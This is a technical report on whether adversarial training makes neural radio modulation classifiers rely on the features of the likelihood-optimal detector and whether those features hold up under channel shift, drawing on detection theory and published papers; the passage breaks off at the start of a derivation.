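# Does adversarial training make radio signal classifiers use the features of the optimal detector, and do those features hold up on new channels?

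## The two claims and the background they need

Modulation classification means deciding, from a received radio signal alone, which scheme the transmitter used to encode its bits. It is needed when the receiver has no prior agreement with the transmitter, as in spectrum monitoring, military listening and jamming. A receiver that knows exactly what happens to a signal between the two antennas can compute how probable the received signal is under each candidate modulation and pick the modulation that makes it most probable. This method is optimal when the candidates are equally likely, meaning that no other rule makes fewer errors. But receivers seldom know that much, and much recent work trains neural networks on example signals instead.

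An adversarial perturbation is a small change to the signal, chosen to raise the network's error. It can make an otherwise accurate classifier fail. Adversarial training, a common defence, trains the network on signals that carry the most damaging small perturbations its trainers can find. In 2021, three researchers in Switzerland argued that this training also makes networks rely on the same signal statistics as the optimal likelihood classifier, and that these networks should therefore cope better with radio conditions absent from their training data.

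That proposal combines two claims, and the first could be true even if the second is false. The alignment claim is that adversarial training makes a network base its decisions on statistics closer to those the likelihood classifier uses. The transfer claim is that a network that uses such statistics loses less accuracy under channel shift, which is a difference between the channel conditions in training and those in use.

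### How the papers word them

The argument started from networks with ordinary training. In *On the benefits of robust models in modulation recognition* (March 2021), Maroto, Bovet and Frossard perturbed signals to fool a convolutional network and found that the perturbations did not push the signals the way the likelihood classifier would require. They concluded that the network had learned spurious correlations in its training data. Their conclusion about new channels varies within the paper. In the introduction, they state without qualification that these networks are susceptible to varying channel conditions. In the section with the experiment, they say only that one can expect the networks to be susceptible to adversarial perturbations and "possibly" to other shifts.

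No experiment in that paper trains a network on one channel and tests it on another. The closest one adds Gaussian noise, at a signal-to-noise ratio of 20 dB, after the attacker has perturbed the signal, which measures how well the attack survives noise. This noise was apparently never added to unperturbed signals, since the tables list the same accuracy on them with and without this step.

*SafeAMC* (Maroto, Bovet and Frossard, 2021), a preprint from May 2021, compares the two kinds of training for automatic modulation classification (AMC). Maroto et al. repeated the inspection on an adversarially trained network and reported features "clearly more aligned with the task". They based this finding on plots of two perturbed signals. They state the transfer claim as an expectation: "We expect robust features to transfer better on varying channel conditions". Their closing section says robust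 training will "possibly" help transfer, and proposes testing this in future work with perturbations modelled on fading channels.

The version of *SafeAMC* that Maroto, Bovet and Frossard published in 2022 at EUSIPCO, a European signal-processing conference, keeps the preprint's sentence beginning "We expect". It softens the preprint's claim that robustness "is the key" to well-aligned features to "may be the key". It still lists fading channels as future work, but drops the remark that they would test transfer. All three papers present the transfer claim as an expectation, and none reports a test of it.

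### From bits to points in a plane

A radio transmitter sends a carrier, which is a sine wave, and varies its amplitude, phase or frequency to convey data. It sends one symbol after another, each carrying a fixed number of bits, as described in *Digital Modulation*, a chapter of the online textbook PySDR. For schemes that vary amplitude, phase or both, a symbol is a point in a plane whose axes are the in-phase (I) and quadrature (Q) components. A modulation's constellation is the set of points it can use. BPSK has two points, at phases of 0 and 180 degrees, and carries one bit per symbol. QPSK has four points a quarter-turn apart and carries two bits per symbol. 16QAM varies amplitude as well as phase, usually has its sixteen points on a square grid, and carries four bits per symbol.

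Denser constellations carry more bits per symbol, but noise causes errors more easily because the points are closer together at the same average power. With average power 1, the two BPSK points are 2 apart, while neighbouring points are about 0.63 apart in 16QAM and about 0.31 apart in 64QAM. Some modulations, such as analogue FM and schemes that switch the carrier between frequencies, have no fixed constellation of this kind.

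Abrupt jumps from one point to the next would occupy too much spectrum, so the transmitter passes the symbols through a pulse-shaping filter. The filter smooths each symbol into a longer pulse, which makes neighbouring pulses overlap. According to PySDR's *Pulse Shaping*, this overlap is harmless as long as every other pulse is zero at the instant when the receiver reads a symbol. Usually the transmitter applies one half of the filter and the receiver applies a matching half, which also gives the best signal-to-noise ratio that a linear filter can reach against white Gaussian noise. The receiver then keeps one value per symbol. If it reads too early or too late, neighbouring symbols distort that value, and a two-point BPSK constellation can show three or four clusters.

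The likelihood classifier and the networks in these papers take different inputs, which matters for any comparison between them. The likelihood classifier works on the filtered points, one per symbol. The networks take the raw samples, typically 1024 per signal, at several samples per symbol. A network can therefore pick up patterns that the receiver filter would have removed.

The channel is everything that alters the signal on its way. Additive white Gaussian noise (AWGN), the simplest model, shifts each received point by an independent random amount with no preferred direction, so each constellation point becomes a round cloud. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), in decibels, fixes the size of the cloud relative to the constellation. Fading comes from reflections. Copies of the signal arrive by several paths and reinforce or cancel one another, and where the delays are short and the channel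 holds steady, the effect on the points is one multiplication:

$$r_n = a\,e^{j\theta}s_n + w_n$$

Here $s_n$ is the transmitted point, $r_n$ the received point, $w_n$ the noise, $a$ a gain and $\theta$ a rotation. The channel scales and rotates the whole constellation. In Rayleigh fading, the model for places with no dominant path, the gain varies widely and deep fades are common. In Rician fading, one strong path makes the gain steadier. With longer delays, successive symbols also overlap.

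Hardware also distorts signals. *The RFML Ecosystem* (Wong, Clark and colleagues, 2020), a survey of machine learning for radio, lists timing, frequency and phase offsets, mismatched sampling rates and non-linear amplifiers, any of which may drift over time. A frequency offset, for example, makes the constellation rotate steadily during reception. The survey also notes that simulated signals are the most common training data in the field, and that training environments are often pristine compared with real ones. Deployed classifiers therefore normally face channel shift.

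### The likelihood of a modulation

Suppose that noise is the only distortion left, with known power $N_0$. Modulation $i$ has $M_i$ equally likely points $s_{i,1},\dots,s_{i,M_i}$. The likelihood of $N$ received points, in the form that Ozdemir, Varshney and colleagues (2012), in *Asymptotic Properties of Likelihood Based Linear Modulation Classification Systems*, give it, is

$$p(\mathbf r\mid i)=\prod_{n=1}^{N}\;\frac{1}{M_i}\sum_{m=1}^{M_i}\frac{1}{\pi N_0}\exp\!\left(-\frac{|r_n-s_{i,m}|^2}{N_0}\right)$$

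The exponential is large when the received point lies close to a given constellation point. The receiver does not know which point the transmitter sent, so it averages over all of them. The noise strikes each symbol independently, so the averages multiply. Bayes' rule turns likelihoods into class probabilities, and with equally likely modulations it reads

$$P(i\mid\mathbf r)=\frac{p(\mathbf r\mid i)}{\sum_j p(\mathbf r\mid j)}$$

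For example, suppose the true signal is BPSK at 20 dB SNR and the only alternative is QPSK, with points at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees. Both BPSK points are also QPSK points, so each received symbol fits a point in either scheme equally well. But the factor $1/M_i$ is 1/2 for BPSK and 1/4 for QPSK, because QPSK spreads its probability over four points instead of two. Each symbol therefore multiplies the odds in favour of BPSK by about 2. After ten symbols, none of them near the other two QPSK points, the odds are about 1024 to 1, a probability of 99.9%.

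*Maximum Likelihood Distillation for Robust Modulation Classification* (Maroto, Bovet and Frossard, 2022) uses such probabilities as training labels, but its printed formulas differ from the ones above. They put $1/M_i$ outside the product, so it counts once instead of once per symbol, and the odds in the example would stay near 2 to 1 however long the signal ran. They also divide logarithms of likelihoods where Bayes' rule divides likelihoods, so if all the logarithms are negative, the less likely modulation receives the larger probability. The paper discards training signals whose most probable modulation is not the true one, which would make little sense if the probabilities were inverted, so the errors are probably in the printed formulas and not in the code.

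A Bayes-optimal classifier still makes errors on a short, noisy signal, but fewer than any other classifier. The SafeAMC preprint says that exact likelihoods lead to perfect recognition, which is true only as the number of symbols grows without bound. Ozdemir and colleagues prove that in this limit the error probability goes to zero at any SNR if the channel is known. This is because different constellations produce different distributions of received points, which a classifier can tell apart given enough symbols.

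The classifier can fail when the channel is unknown. Suppose, in the same example, that the channel rotates the BPSK signal by 90 degrees while the classifier assumes no rotation. The received points then fall where only QPSK has points. The BPSK likelihood per symbol is about $e^{-200}$ times its value for a perfect fit, so the classifier chooses QPSK with near certainty. Much smaller errors affect dense constellations. A rotation of six degrees moves the corner points of 64QAM by about half the distance between neighbouring points. Maroto and colleagues warn that even small errors in the assumed channel parameters do major damage, and they rule out estimating the parameters first for that reason.

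The rule has versions for unknown channels. One treats gain, phase and noise power as random and averages over them as well as the symbols. Another, the hybrid likelihood ratio test, averages over the symbols but searches, separately for each modulation, for the gain, phase and noise power that fit best. Ozdemir and colleagues show that the hybrid test's error also goes to zero as the number of symbols grows, but could not prove the same for full averaging. Both versions need far more computation than the known-channel formula, which takes at most a few hundred distances per symbol for any one constellation up to 256QAM. A search over a hundred candidate values each of gain, phase and noise power would repeat that work a million times. *Accumulated Polar Feature-based Deep Learning for Efficient and Lightweight Automatic Modulation Classification* (2020) lists the same two drawbacks, heavy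 computation and sensitivity to the channel. These drawbacks explain why the exact rule mostly serves as a benchmark and rarely runs in a live receiver.

They also expose a gap between the alignment claim and the transfer claim. The likelihood classifier is optimal for a stated channel, which in SafeAMC's inspection of features is AWGN at 20 dB. A network that copied it perfectly would copy its failure under rotation as well. When the channel $h$ varies, the optimal class probabilities for a signal $x$ are a weighted average, which Maroto and colleagues write out in their 2022 paper:

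$$P(i\mid x)=\sum_h P(i\mid x,h)\,P(h\mid x)$$

The weights $P(h\mid x)$ depend on how common each channel is, so the optimal classifier changes if the mix of channels in use differs from the mix in training. There is still some reason to expect the optimal detector's features to hold up on new channels. Distances to constellation points stay meaningful on a new channel once the receiver has corrected for gain and rotation, whereas an accidental pattern in the training samples may not be present there at all. But this argument depends on that correction, and it does not follow from alignment alone.

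### Perturbations and adversarial training

Let $x$ be the signal as the network receives it, $y$ its true modulation, $\theta$ the network's weights, and $L$ the loss, a number that grows as the network gives the true class less probability. In all of these papers the adversarial perturbation is the solution of

$$\delta^*=\arg\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(x+\delta,\,y;\,\theta)$$

where $\|\delta\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any single sample value. A targeted perturbation instead lowers the loss for a class of the attacker's choice, such as BPSK. Nobody can solve the maximisation exactly for a deep network, so attackers follow the gradient of the loss with respect to the signal. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one step and moves every sample value by the full $\varepsilon$ in whichever direction raises the loss:

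$$\delta=\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x,y;\theta)\big)$$

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps, recomputes the gradient after each, and brings the perturbation back within the limit if it exceeds it. It finds stronger perturbations but takes more computation. Maroto and colleagues call it projected gradient ascent in the preprint, which is more accurate because the method increases the loss. They use seven steps in training and twenty in testing.

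Radio signals differ greatly in power, so a fixed $\varepsilon$ would be negligible for one and overwhelming for another. Maroto and colleagues therefore measure a perturbation's strength by the signal-to-perturbation ratio (SPR), ten times the base-10 logarithm of signal power over perturbation power. A higher SPR means a weaker perturbation. At 20 dB, the perturbation has 1% of the signal's power, or a tenth of its amplitude; at 15 dB, it has about 3% of the power. In their test on clean signals, white noise needed about 28 dB more power than an FGSM perturbation, a factor of roughly 600, to degrade the network's performance as much.

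A perturbation is supposed to be too small to change the true answer, but at 20 dB it may be large enough to do so for dense constellations. Moving every 16QAM point onto the nearest 64QAM point takes about 4% of the signal's power, by a calculation from the two grids. A perturbation at 20 dB has 1% of the signal's power, so it can move the points half of the way if the receiver filter passes all of it. Both versions of SafeAMC acknowledge that at this strength a perturbed 16QAM signal may really have become 64QAM, or the reverse. A network marked wrong on such a signal may be giving the same answer as the optimal classifier.

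Adversarial training puts the maximisation inside the training objective. Over $J$ training signals it seeks

$$\min_\theta\;\frac1J\sum_{i=1}^{J}\;\max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(x_i+\delta_i,\,y_i;\,\theta)$$

For each signal, the trainer computes a perturbation against the current network, measures the loss on the perturbed signal, and adjusts the weights to reduce that loss. Setting $\delta_i=0$ gives ordinary training. Because the perturbations depend on the weights, the trainer must recompute them on every pass through the data. With seven PGD steps, each update takes about eight gradient computations instead of one. The resulting network is usually somewhat less accurate on unperturbed signals than one trained ordinarily.

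Maroto and colleagues connect adversarial training to the likelihood classifier through an idea from image recognition, that a network may use two kinds of feature. Non-robust features predict the label well on ordinary test data, but a small perturbation can reverse their relation to it. Robust features resist such perturbations, and the paper also describes them as "aligned with the true predictors of the task". The objective above enforces only the resistance, and it contains no constellation points or likelihoods. Proof or measurement is therefore needed to show that a network that resists small perturbations has found the distances on which the optimal rule depends. Both kinds of feature are also defined on a single data distribution, so a robust feature may fail on a new channel where a non-robust one holds up.

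## Theory: when the robust classifier and the optimal detector coincide

Theorists have made exact comparisons of the most robust classifier and the optimal detector in a few simple settings. In the simplest, the task is telling apart two known signals in Gaussian noise, and both the classifier and the detector have short formulas. The two agree under some conditions and differ under others, even when the designer knows the signals and the noise distribution perfectly.

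### The matched filter and its robust counterpart

Suppose a transmitter sends either a signal $m$, which is a list of $d$ sample values, or its negative $-m$, with equal probability. The receiver knows $m$ and observes

$$x=y\,m+n,\qquad y\in\{+1,-1\},\qquad n\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

The noise is white, with power $\sigma^2$ in every sample. As with constellation points, a signal is more probable the closer it lies to what the receiver observed, so the optimal detector chooses the nearer of $m$ and $-m$. The squared distances differ by

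$$\|x+m\|_2^2-\|x-m\|_2^2=4\,m\cdot x$$

so only the sign of $m\cdot x$ matters. This detector is the matched filter. It multiplies each received sample by the corresponding sample of the expected signal and adds up the products.

Now take any linear filter with weights $w$, which decides by the sign of $w\cdot x$. When the transmitter sends $m$, this sum has mean $w\cdot m$ and standard deviation $\sigma\|w\|_2$. The error probability is therefore

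$$Q\!\left(\frac{w\cdot m}{\sigma\|w\|_2}\right)$$

where $Q(t)$ is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable exceeds $t$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the fraction is largest when $w$ is proportional to $m$, which gives the matched filter again and an error of $Q(\|m\|_2/\sigma)$.

Next, let an attacker change each sample by at most $\varepsilon$, the $\ell_\infty$ limit that Maroto and colleagues use. The most harmful change moves every sample by the full $\varepsilon$ against the sign of its weight, which lowers $w\cdot x$ by $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$, where $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights. The error becomes

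$$Q\!\left(\frac{w\cdot m-\varepsilon\|w\|_1}{\sigma\|w\|_2}\right)$$

If the weights have the same signs as $m$, the numerator equals $\sum_i|w_i|(|m_i|-\varepsilon)$. A sample with $|m_i|<\varepsilon$ only lowers this sum, so its best weight is zero. For the remaining samples Cauchy–Schwarz applies as before, and the best filter is

$$w_i=\mathrm{sign}(m_i)\,\max(|m_i|-\varepsilon,\,0)$$

Statisticians call this operation soft thresholding. It shrinks every coordinate of $m$ by $\varepsilon$ and drops the ones that are smaller than $\varepsilon$.

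Under an $\ell_2$ limit, by contrast, which bounds the perturbation's total energy, the matched filter remains the best filter. The worst perturbation lowers $w\cdot x$ by $\varepsilon\|w\|_2$, so the argument of $Q$ falls by the same amount, $\varepsilon/\sigma$, for every filter.

That agreement depends on white noise. Noise is coloured when its samples are correlated or differ in power, as happens after a receiver's input filter. With noise covariance $\Sigma$, the optimal filter is $\Sigma^{-1}m$, which gives extra weight to directions with little noise. Under an $\ell_2$ attack the best filter is

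$$w=(\Sigma+\kappa I)^{-1}m$$

where $\kappa$ is a positive number that grows with $\varepsilon$. This is the optimal filter for a channel with additional white noise of power $\kappa$. Additional noise matters most in the quiet directions, so the robust filter relies on them less. Take two samples, one with mean 1 and noise variance 1, the other with mean 0.1 and noise variance 0.01. The optimal filter weights the second sample ten times as heavily as the first. It errs 7.9% of the time on clean signals and 24.1% under an $\ell_2$ attack with $\varepsilon=0.1$. The best filter under attack weights the second sample only 1.6 times as heavily and errs 12.6% and 16.9%.

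A neural network could not improve on these filters in this setting. Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019) proved in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* that a linear rule has the lowest attacked error of any classifier when the two classes are equally likely and have opposite means and the same noise. Their argument starts from a simple attack that shifts every signal of the first class by $-z$ and every signal of the second by $+z$. The classifier then faces two Gaussian clouds centred on $\pm(m-z)$, and no rule can separate them better than the optimal detector for those two centres. The attacker picks the $z$ that brings the clouds closest together. Under an $\ell_\infty$ limit in white noise, this choice makes $m-z$ exactly the soft-thresholded signal above, and the robust filter's attacked error equals the resulting lower bound.

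So the robust filter is the optimal detector for the signals after the worst attack. It coincides with the ordinary optimal detector when the attack shortens $m$ without changing its direction. Bhagoji and colleagues state more generally that if the norm that limits the attack matches the geometry of the noise, the same classifier is optimal at every attack strength. If they do not match, the best classifier can change with the strength. An $\ell_\infty$ limit does not match white noise, but the best classifier still stays the same if all coordinates of $m$ have the same size, because the attack then shrinks them in proportion.

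Modulation classification is harder than the task in this model because the receiver does not know the symbols. Both BPSK and QPSK signals average to zero over all possible symbol sequences, so no linear filter can tell them apart. The Gaussian results still refute a general rule that robustness leads to the optimal detector's features, but how far the two sets of features differ for a particular pair of modulations remains an open question.

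### One strong feature and a hundred weak ones

The next example is original, and its figures come from the formulas above. One sample has mean 1, a hundred others have mean 0.1, the noise has unit variance, and the attacker may change each sample by up to 0.1. The weak samples together contribute as much to $\|m\|_2^2=2$ as the strong one. The matched filter uses all the samples, but the robust filter uses only the strong one because the attack can completely erase the others. The lower rows of the table show how the same two filters perform when the channel changes. The last column gives the lowest error any classifier could reach in each condition.

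| Condition | Matched filter | Robust filter | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original channel, no attack | 7.9% | 15.9% | 7.9% |
| Original channel, attacked | 26.2% | 18.4% | 18.4% |
| Weak samples change sign | 50.0% | 15.9% | 7.9% |
| Strong sample fades to 0.3 | 17.9% | 38.2% | 14.8% |
| All samples fade by half | 24.0% | 30.9% | 24.0% |

The first two rows are counterexamples to the general alignment claim. The weak samples carry information about the signal, and the optimal detector uses them, but a robust filter must exclude them no matter how much training data is available.

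The transfer claim holds in one of the altered channels and fails in another. When the weak samples change sign, their contribution cancels that of the strong sample, so the matched filter does no better than guessing, but the robust filter is unaffected. When the strong sample fades, the robust filter has no other samples to use, while the matched filter's error stays within about three percentage points of the best possible. More generally, if the strong sample keeps a fraction $s$ of its strength and the weak ones keep a fraction $t$, the robust filter does better only when $t$ is below about $0.41\,s$. Which filter transfers better therefore depends on which features the channel alters, and this can't be inferred from the training attack.

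In the last row, where everything fades by half, the robust filter loses 15.0 percentage points of accuracy and the matched filter loses 16.1, but the robust filter is still less accurate on the new channel. Which filter transfers better therefore depends on whether one measures the drop in accuracy or the accuracy on the new channel.

This attack is strong relative to the signal, with about half its power (an SPR of 3 dB), although it has only 1% of the noise power. At an SPR of 20 dB, the limit would be 0.014, the robust filter would keep every weak sample at almost its full weight, and the two filters' error rates would differ by less than 0.1 percentage points with or without the attack. However, the size of $\varepsilon$ matters relative to the difference between the classes, and two dense constellations can both be strong signals yet differ very little.

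### Attacks that merge classes

Bhagoji and colleagues also have a theorem for two equally likely classes with arbitrary distributions. They call two signals adversarially indistinguishable if the attacker can turn both into the same received signal. A classifier can be right about at most one of them. Now pair the signals of one class with those of the other so that as few pairs as possible remain distinguishable, which is a problem of optimal transport with a cost of 1 for each distinguishable pair. If $C$ is the share that remains, the lowest attacked error of any classifier is

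$$\frac{1-C}{2}$$

*Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness*, a paper from 2020, uses the same approach to derive further bounds of this kind.

The theorem limits how well any classifier can tell 16QAM from 64QAM under attack. At average power 1, every in-phase or quadrature value in 64QAM lies within 0.177 of a value in 16QAM. Replacing each value with the nearest 16QAM value turns a random 64QAM signal into a random 16QAM signal. An attacker who can move each value by 0.089 can therefore move both signals to their midpoint, so $C=0$ and every classifier errs at least half the time on this pair. This also holds with noise, since one can pair signals that carry the same noise. The perturbation has about 1.6% of the signal's power, an SPR of 18 dB. This is an original calculation for an attack on the filtered points, and the threshold for an attack on raw samples would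 be somewhat different. Still, 18 dB is close enough to 20 dB to support Maroto and colleagues' caveat about these two modulations.

With more than two classes, a robust classifier may never predict one of them. *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues, 2020) studies three Gaussian classes on a line under an $\ell_2$ attack. The classifier assigns the interval between two thresholds to the middle class. If that interval is narrower than $2\varepsilon$, the attacker can push every signal in it across a threshold, so the interval doesn't improve robust accuracy. The best thresholds are therefore either more than $2\varepsilon$ apart or identical, in which case the middle class is never predicted. A tiny change in how common the classes are can switch the best pair from one case to the other. Dobriban and colleagues expect similar jumps with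 more classes.

Their formulas imply that this can happen even when the classes are equally common. For example, when the three means are one noise standard deviation apart and the attacker can move a signal by 0.3 standard deviations, a classifier that uses all three classes is wrong 41.1% of the time without an attack and 56.1% with one. A classifier that never chooses the middle class is wrong 43.9% of the time without an attack and 49.5% with one, so robust training would favour it. The optimal detector for clean signals would still choose the middle class whenever the received value fell near that class's mean.

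For two classes in white noise under an $\ell_2$ attack, Dobriban and colleagues' results are more favourable to the alignment claim. They proved that the optimal robust classifier and the Bayes-optimal one are identical if the classes are equally common. Otherwise, the filter keeps the same direction but the threshold moves further in favour of the common class. In one case they plot, one class makes up 20% of the signals, $\|m\|_2=1$, the noise has unit variance and $\varepsilon=0.5$. By their formula, the Bayes-optimal threshold gives error rates of 11.2% on clean signals and 20.8% on attacked ones, while the robust threshold gives 13.7% and 18.6%. Always guessing the common class would give 20%. Both classifiers use the same feature here, so a lower clean accuracy after robust training does not by itself prove that the features have changed.

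### Robust versions of the likelihood test

Statisticians worked on robust detection decades before anyone attacked neural networks. The survey *Minimax Robust Detection* (2021) dates the field to a 1965 paper by Peter Huber. Huber assumed that the true distributions are only near the designer's nominal ones, for instance because a small share of the observations come from an unknown source. A minimax test minimises the error in the worst such case. According to the survey, designing one reduces, under mild assumptions, to finding a pair of least favourable distributions, one near each nominal distribution. The minimax test is then the ordinary likelihood ratio test between these two. *Old Bands, New Tracks* (2015) describes the intuition behind Huber and Strassen's later criterion as choosing the two to be "as similar as possible". The two shifted Gaussians in Bhagoji and colleagues' proof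 have the same role as the least favourable pair.

Huber's solution was a clipped likelihood ratio test, which limits how much any single observation can contribute. In the earlier choice between BPSK and QPSK at 20 dB, each ordinary BPSK symbol doubles the odds in favour of BPSK. One stray symbol near a point that only QPSK has would multiply the odds against BPSK by roughly $e^{200}$ and override any realistic number of ordinary symbols. If the test limits each symbol's effect on the odds to a factor of 10 in either direction, ten ordinary symbols and one stray one still leave odds of about 100 to 1 for BPSK.

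This is the closest the classical theory comes to supporting the alignment claim, because the clipped test computes the same likelihood ratio for each symbol as the optimal detector and changes only the extreme values. But the clipped test is not robust to every channel shift. If the channel rotates the whole BPSK signal by 90 degrees, every symbol favours QPSK by the maximum factor, and the clipped test fails just as the ordinary one does. To withstand rotation, the designer would have to include rotated signals among the distributions the test must handle. Later researchers have defined nearness in many other ways; *Asymptotically Minimax Robust Likelihood Ratio Test* (2026) cites tests based on relative entropy, alpha-divergence and Wasserstein distance. Each test's guarantee covers only the distributions that count as near under its own definition.

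Adversarial perturbations also differ from Huber's stray observations. Puranik, Madhow and Pedarsani (2021), in *Generalized Likelihood Ratio Test for Adversarially Robust Hypothesis Testing*, point out that classical work mostly concerns outliers that are independent of the signal, whereas an attacker chooses the perturbation to suit it. They treat the perturbation as one more unknown quantity. For each class $k$ with mean $\mu_k$, their test finds the permitted perturbation that best explains the received signal, and then compares how well the classes fit. The hybrid likelihood test for unknown channels handles gain and phase in the same way. With an $\ell_\infty$ limit and white noise, the test picks the class with the smallest

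$$C_k=\big\|g_\varepsilon(x-\mu_k)\big\|_2^2$$

where $g_\varepsilon$ is soft thresholding applied to each coordinate. The robust filter thresholds the expected signal and so discards weak coordinates permanently. This test thresholds the distance between the received and the expected signal, so it still draws on every coordinate.

Puranik and colleagues show that the generalised test and the robust filter have nearly the same error under the full attack when the noise is weak. In their simulations, the generalised test often does much better when the attack is weaker than its designer assumed. In one of their cases, designing for the worst case gives up nearly all the useful information and gains very little. The case has twenty coordinates, two with mean 1.1 and eighteen with mean 0.9, with unit noise and an attack limit of 1. The robust filter can use only the first two coordinates. By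 their formula, it errs about 6% of the time without an attack, compared with about 0.002% for the matched filter, and 44% of the time under the full attack.

Their test is evidence that a detector can become more robust while still using the optimal detector's distances. But it helps little in the example with one strong and a hundred weak samples. The noise there typically has size 1, so thresholding the distances at 0.1 changes them very little, and the test behaves almost like the matched filter and is about as vulnerable. These results also don't establish that adversarial training leads a network to such a test. A minimax objective favours the classifier with the lowest error at the full attack strength, even if another classifier does better under weaker attacks.

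### What training can find

All the results so far concern the best possible classifier. A trained network may fall short of it because it learns from a limited number of signals and because gradient descent reaches only some solutions. In either case, adversarial training could still improve the network's features.

Bhagoji and colleagues compared adversarially trained networks with the lowest error under attack that their transport bound allows, using pairs of classes from three image datasets. The networks had higher error than this bound, and the gap grew with attack strength. Beyond a certain strength, which differed between datasets, training no longer converged. An adversarially trained network is therefore not necessarily close to the optimal robust classifier, let alone to the optimal detector for clean signals.

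The loss function is a smaller obstacle. Networks minimise a smooth loss, such as the logistic loss, rather than the error rate itself. Dobriban and colleagues proved that for linear classifiers and two equally common Gaussian classes under attack, any strictly decreasing loss leads to the same best weights as the error rate.

In this simple model, the alignment claim is best supported when training data are limited. A trainer who does not know $m$ would naturally estimate it with $\hat m$, the average of the training signals after each is multiplied by its label. Dobriban and colleagues show that training a linear classifier with a linear loss under an $\ell_\infty$ attack, with the length of the weight vector bounded, gives weights proportional to the soft-thresholded version of $\hat m$. The thresholding removes coordinates that look useful only by chance.

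The benefit can be large. Suppose one sample has mean 1, a thousand others carry no information, the noise has unit variance, and training uses 100 signals. Each useless sample receives a random weight of about 0.1, and together these weights let in enough noise that the ordinary filter errs about 38% of the time, compared with 15.9% for the optimal filter. Thresholding at 0.3 removes nearly all the random weights and lowers the error to about 16%. In this calculation, which is also original to this report, adversarial training does what Maroto and colleagues propose, and it improves clean accuracy as well.

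But thresholding depends only on the size of a coordinate, so it removes weak genuine patterns as well as accidental ones. In the earlier example, it removed the genuine ones. With more data, the accidental weights shrink on their own, but the genuine features are still lost. The useful effect is also not specific to attacks, since subtracting $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$ from the margin penalizes large weights, and a trainer can impose such a penalty directly. To show that the attack itself helps, an experiment would need to compare adversarial training with ordinary training under a well-chosen penalty.

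Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Feature Purification*, give a stronger argument because it concerns the features a neural network actually learns. They assume that each input is a sum of a few patterns from a large set, plus noise, and that the label depends on the sign of a weighted sum of the pattern strengths. All patterns matter about equally. The network has one hidden layer, whose units respond only when their input exceeds a threshold. They prove that, under these assumptions, ordinary training produces a network with nearly perfect clean accuracy and almost no robust accuracy.

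Allen-Zhu and Li trace the weakness to what they call dense mixtures. Many hidden units learn one pattern almost correctly, but gradient descent also adds a very small amount of all the others. An ordinary input contains few patterns, so the additions barely affect the output. But an attacker can push slightly along all the patterns at once, and the additions combine to reverse the decision. This happens even with unlimited training data, so it is a different problem from the accidental weights above. Allen-Zhu and Li prove that if adversarial training starts from the ordinarily trained network, it removes the mixtures and makes the network almost perfectly robust. Even training against a simple one-step attack protects the network from every perturbation within the same limit.

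Only the patterns used to build the data remain, which is close to what Maroto and colleagues mean by features aligned with the task. Removing the mixtures does not reduce clean accuracy in this model, because the patterns contain everything the label depends on. The weak samples in the earlier example differed because each added information that the strong sample did not have.

Under Allen-Zhu and Li's theorem, a robust unit also points in almost the same direction as the ordinary unit it started from, so ordinary training must already have found most of the right feature. They report a similar pattern in image networks. An ordinarily trained ResNet-34, a standard image classifier, had over 80% clean accuracy and no robust accuracy on small photographs. Adversarial training brought it to over 65% clean and over 42% robust accuracy, while most of its features stayed highly correlated with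 the earlier ones. These results fit poorly with the view that ordinary networks rely on spurious correlations and robust ones on the true predictors.

The theorem assumes that inputs are sparse, meaning that each consists of a few patterns out of many. A PSK or QAM signal has a pulse in every symbol slot, so it is not sparse in terms of its pulses. It may be sparse in some other description, but a proof for modulated signals would first have to find one. The theorem also assumes that training and test inputs come from the same distribution, so even if its other assumptions hold, it does not guarantee that the features will hold up on new channels.

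## What a network's own perturbations show about its features

No theorem yet covers networks trained on modulated signals, so the alignment claim depends on inspecting such networks. Maroto and colleagues did this with adversarial perturbations. They reason that a perturbation that makes a network more confident of BPSK must add a feature the network uses to identify BPSK. In modulation classification, researchers can compare that feature with the correct ones, which the likelihood formula gives. They can't do this in image recognition, where nobody can write down the correct features.

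Maroto and colleagues simulated 10,000 signals of 1,024 samples for each of 16 digital modulations, including BPSK, QPSK, 16QAM, 64QAM and PAM4, which has four points in a row on the in-phase axis. The only distortion was AWGN at 20 dB SNR. They trained VT_CNN2_BF, a small convolutional network, once normally and once adversarially. For a given test signal, they then computed one FGSM step at 20 dB SPR that raised the network's confidence in BPSK, and plotted the symbols in the constellation plane before and after the step.

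In the March 2021 paper, the ordinary network correctly classified 100% of the unperturbed test signals, but only 4.8% under a 20-step attack at 20 dB SPR. Maroto and colleagues perturbed one test signal of each class and published the plots for BPSK and QPSK. In the QPSK plot, they saw a "very slight general shift" towards the BPSK points, but most symbols moved in the wrong direction.

In both versions of SafeAMC, the adversarially trained network's perturbation moved the QPSK symbols further towards the BPSK points than the ordinary network's did at the same perturbation strength. The smaller shift fooled the ordinary network, but the larger one did not make the adversarially trained network classify the signal as BPSK. On the BPSK signal, the ordinary network's perturbation moved symbols "seemingly in random directions" and left the noise around the BPSK points as large as before. The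 adversarially trained network's perturbation reduced the spread of the quadrature values but not that of the in-phase values.

Maroto and colleagues had expected both spreads to shrink. They explain the exception by noting that only BPSK and PAM4 signals have almost no quadrature component, which they say makes that component matter more for the prediction. They call this class imbalance, but each class has the same number of signals, so the imbalance is in the kinds of modulation.

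The QPSK result is easier to interpret because the perturbation is too small to change the optimal classifier's answer. When the points lie at distance 1 from the centre, a perturbation at 20 dB SPR can move the symbols by about 0.1 on average. A QPSK point on the diagonal is 0.77 from the nearest BPSK point, so even a perfectly aimed perturbation leaves it much closer to its original position than to any BPSK point. By the likelihood formula, each such symbol still favours QPSK by a factor of more than $e^{40}$. The adversarially trained network gave the same answer as the optimal classifier would, and the ordinary network did not. This is good evidence that the ordinary network departs from the optimal rule, but weaker evidence that the adversarially trained network follows it, because adversarial training directly rewards correct answers on perturbed signals, whatever features produce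 them.

### The gradient of the optimal classifier

Judging the BPSK result requires knowing what the optimal classifier's own perturbation would look like. In the preprint, Maroto and colleagues state that it shifts each symbol to the closest point of the target modulation. The derivation below, which is new to this report, shows that this is right for the likelihood of BPSK but not for its probability relative to the other classes.

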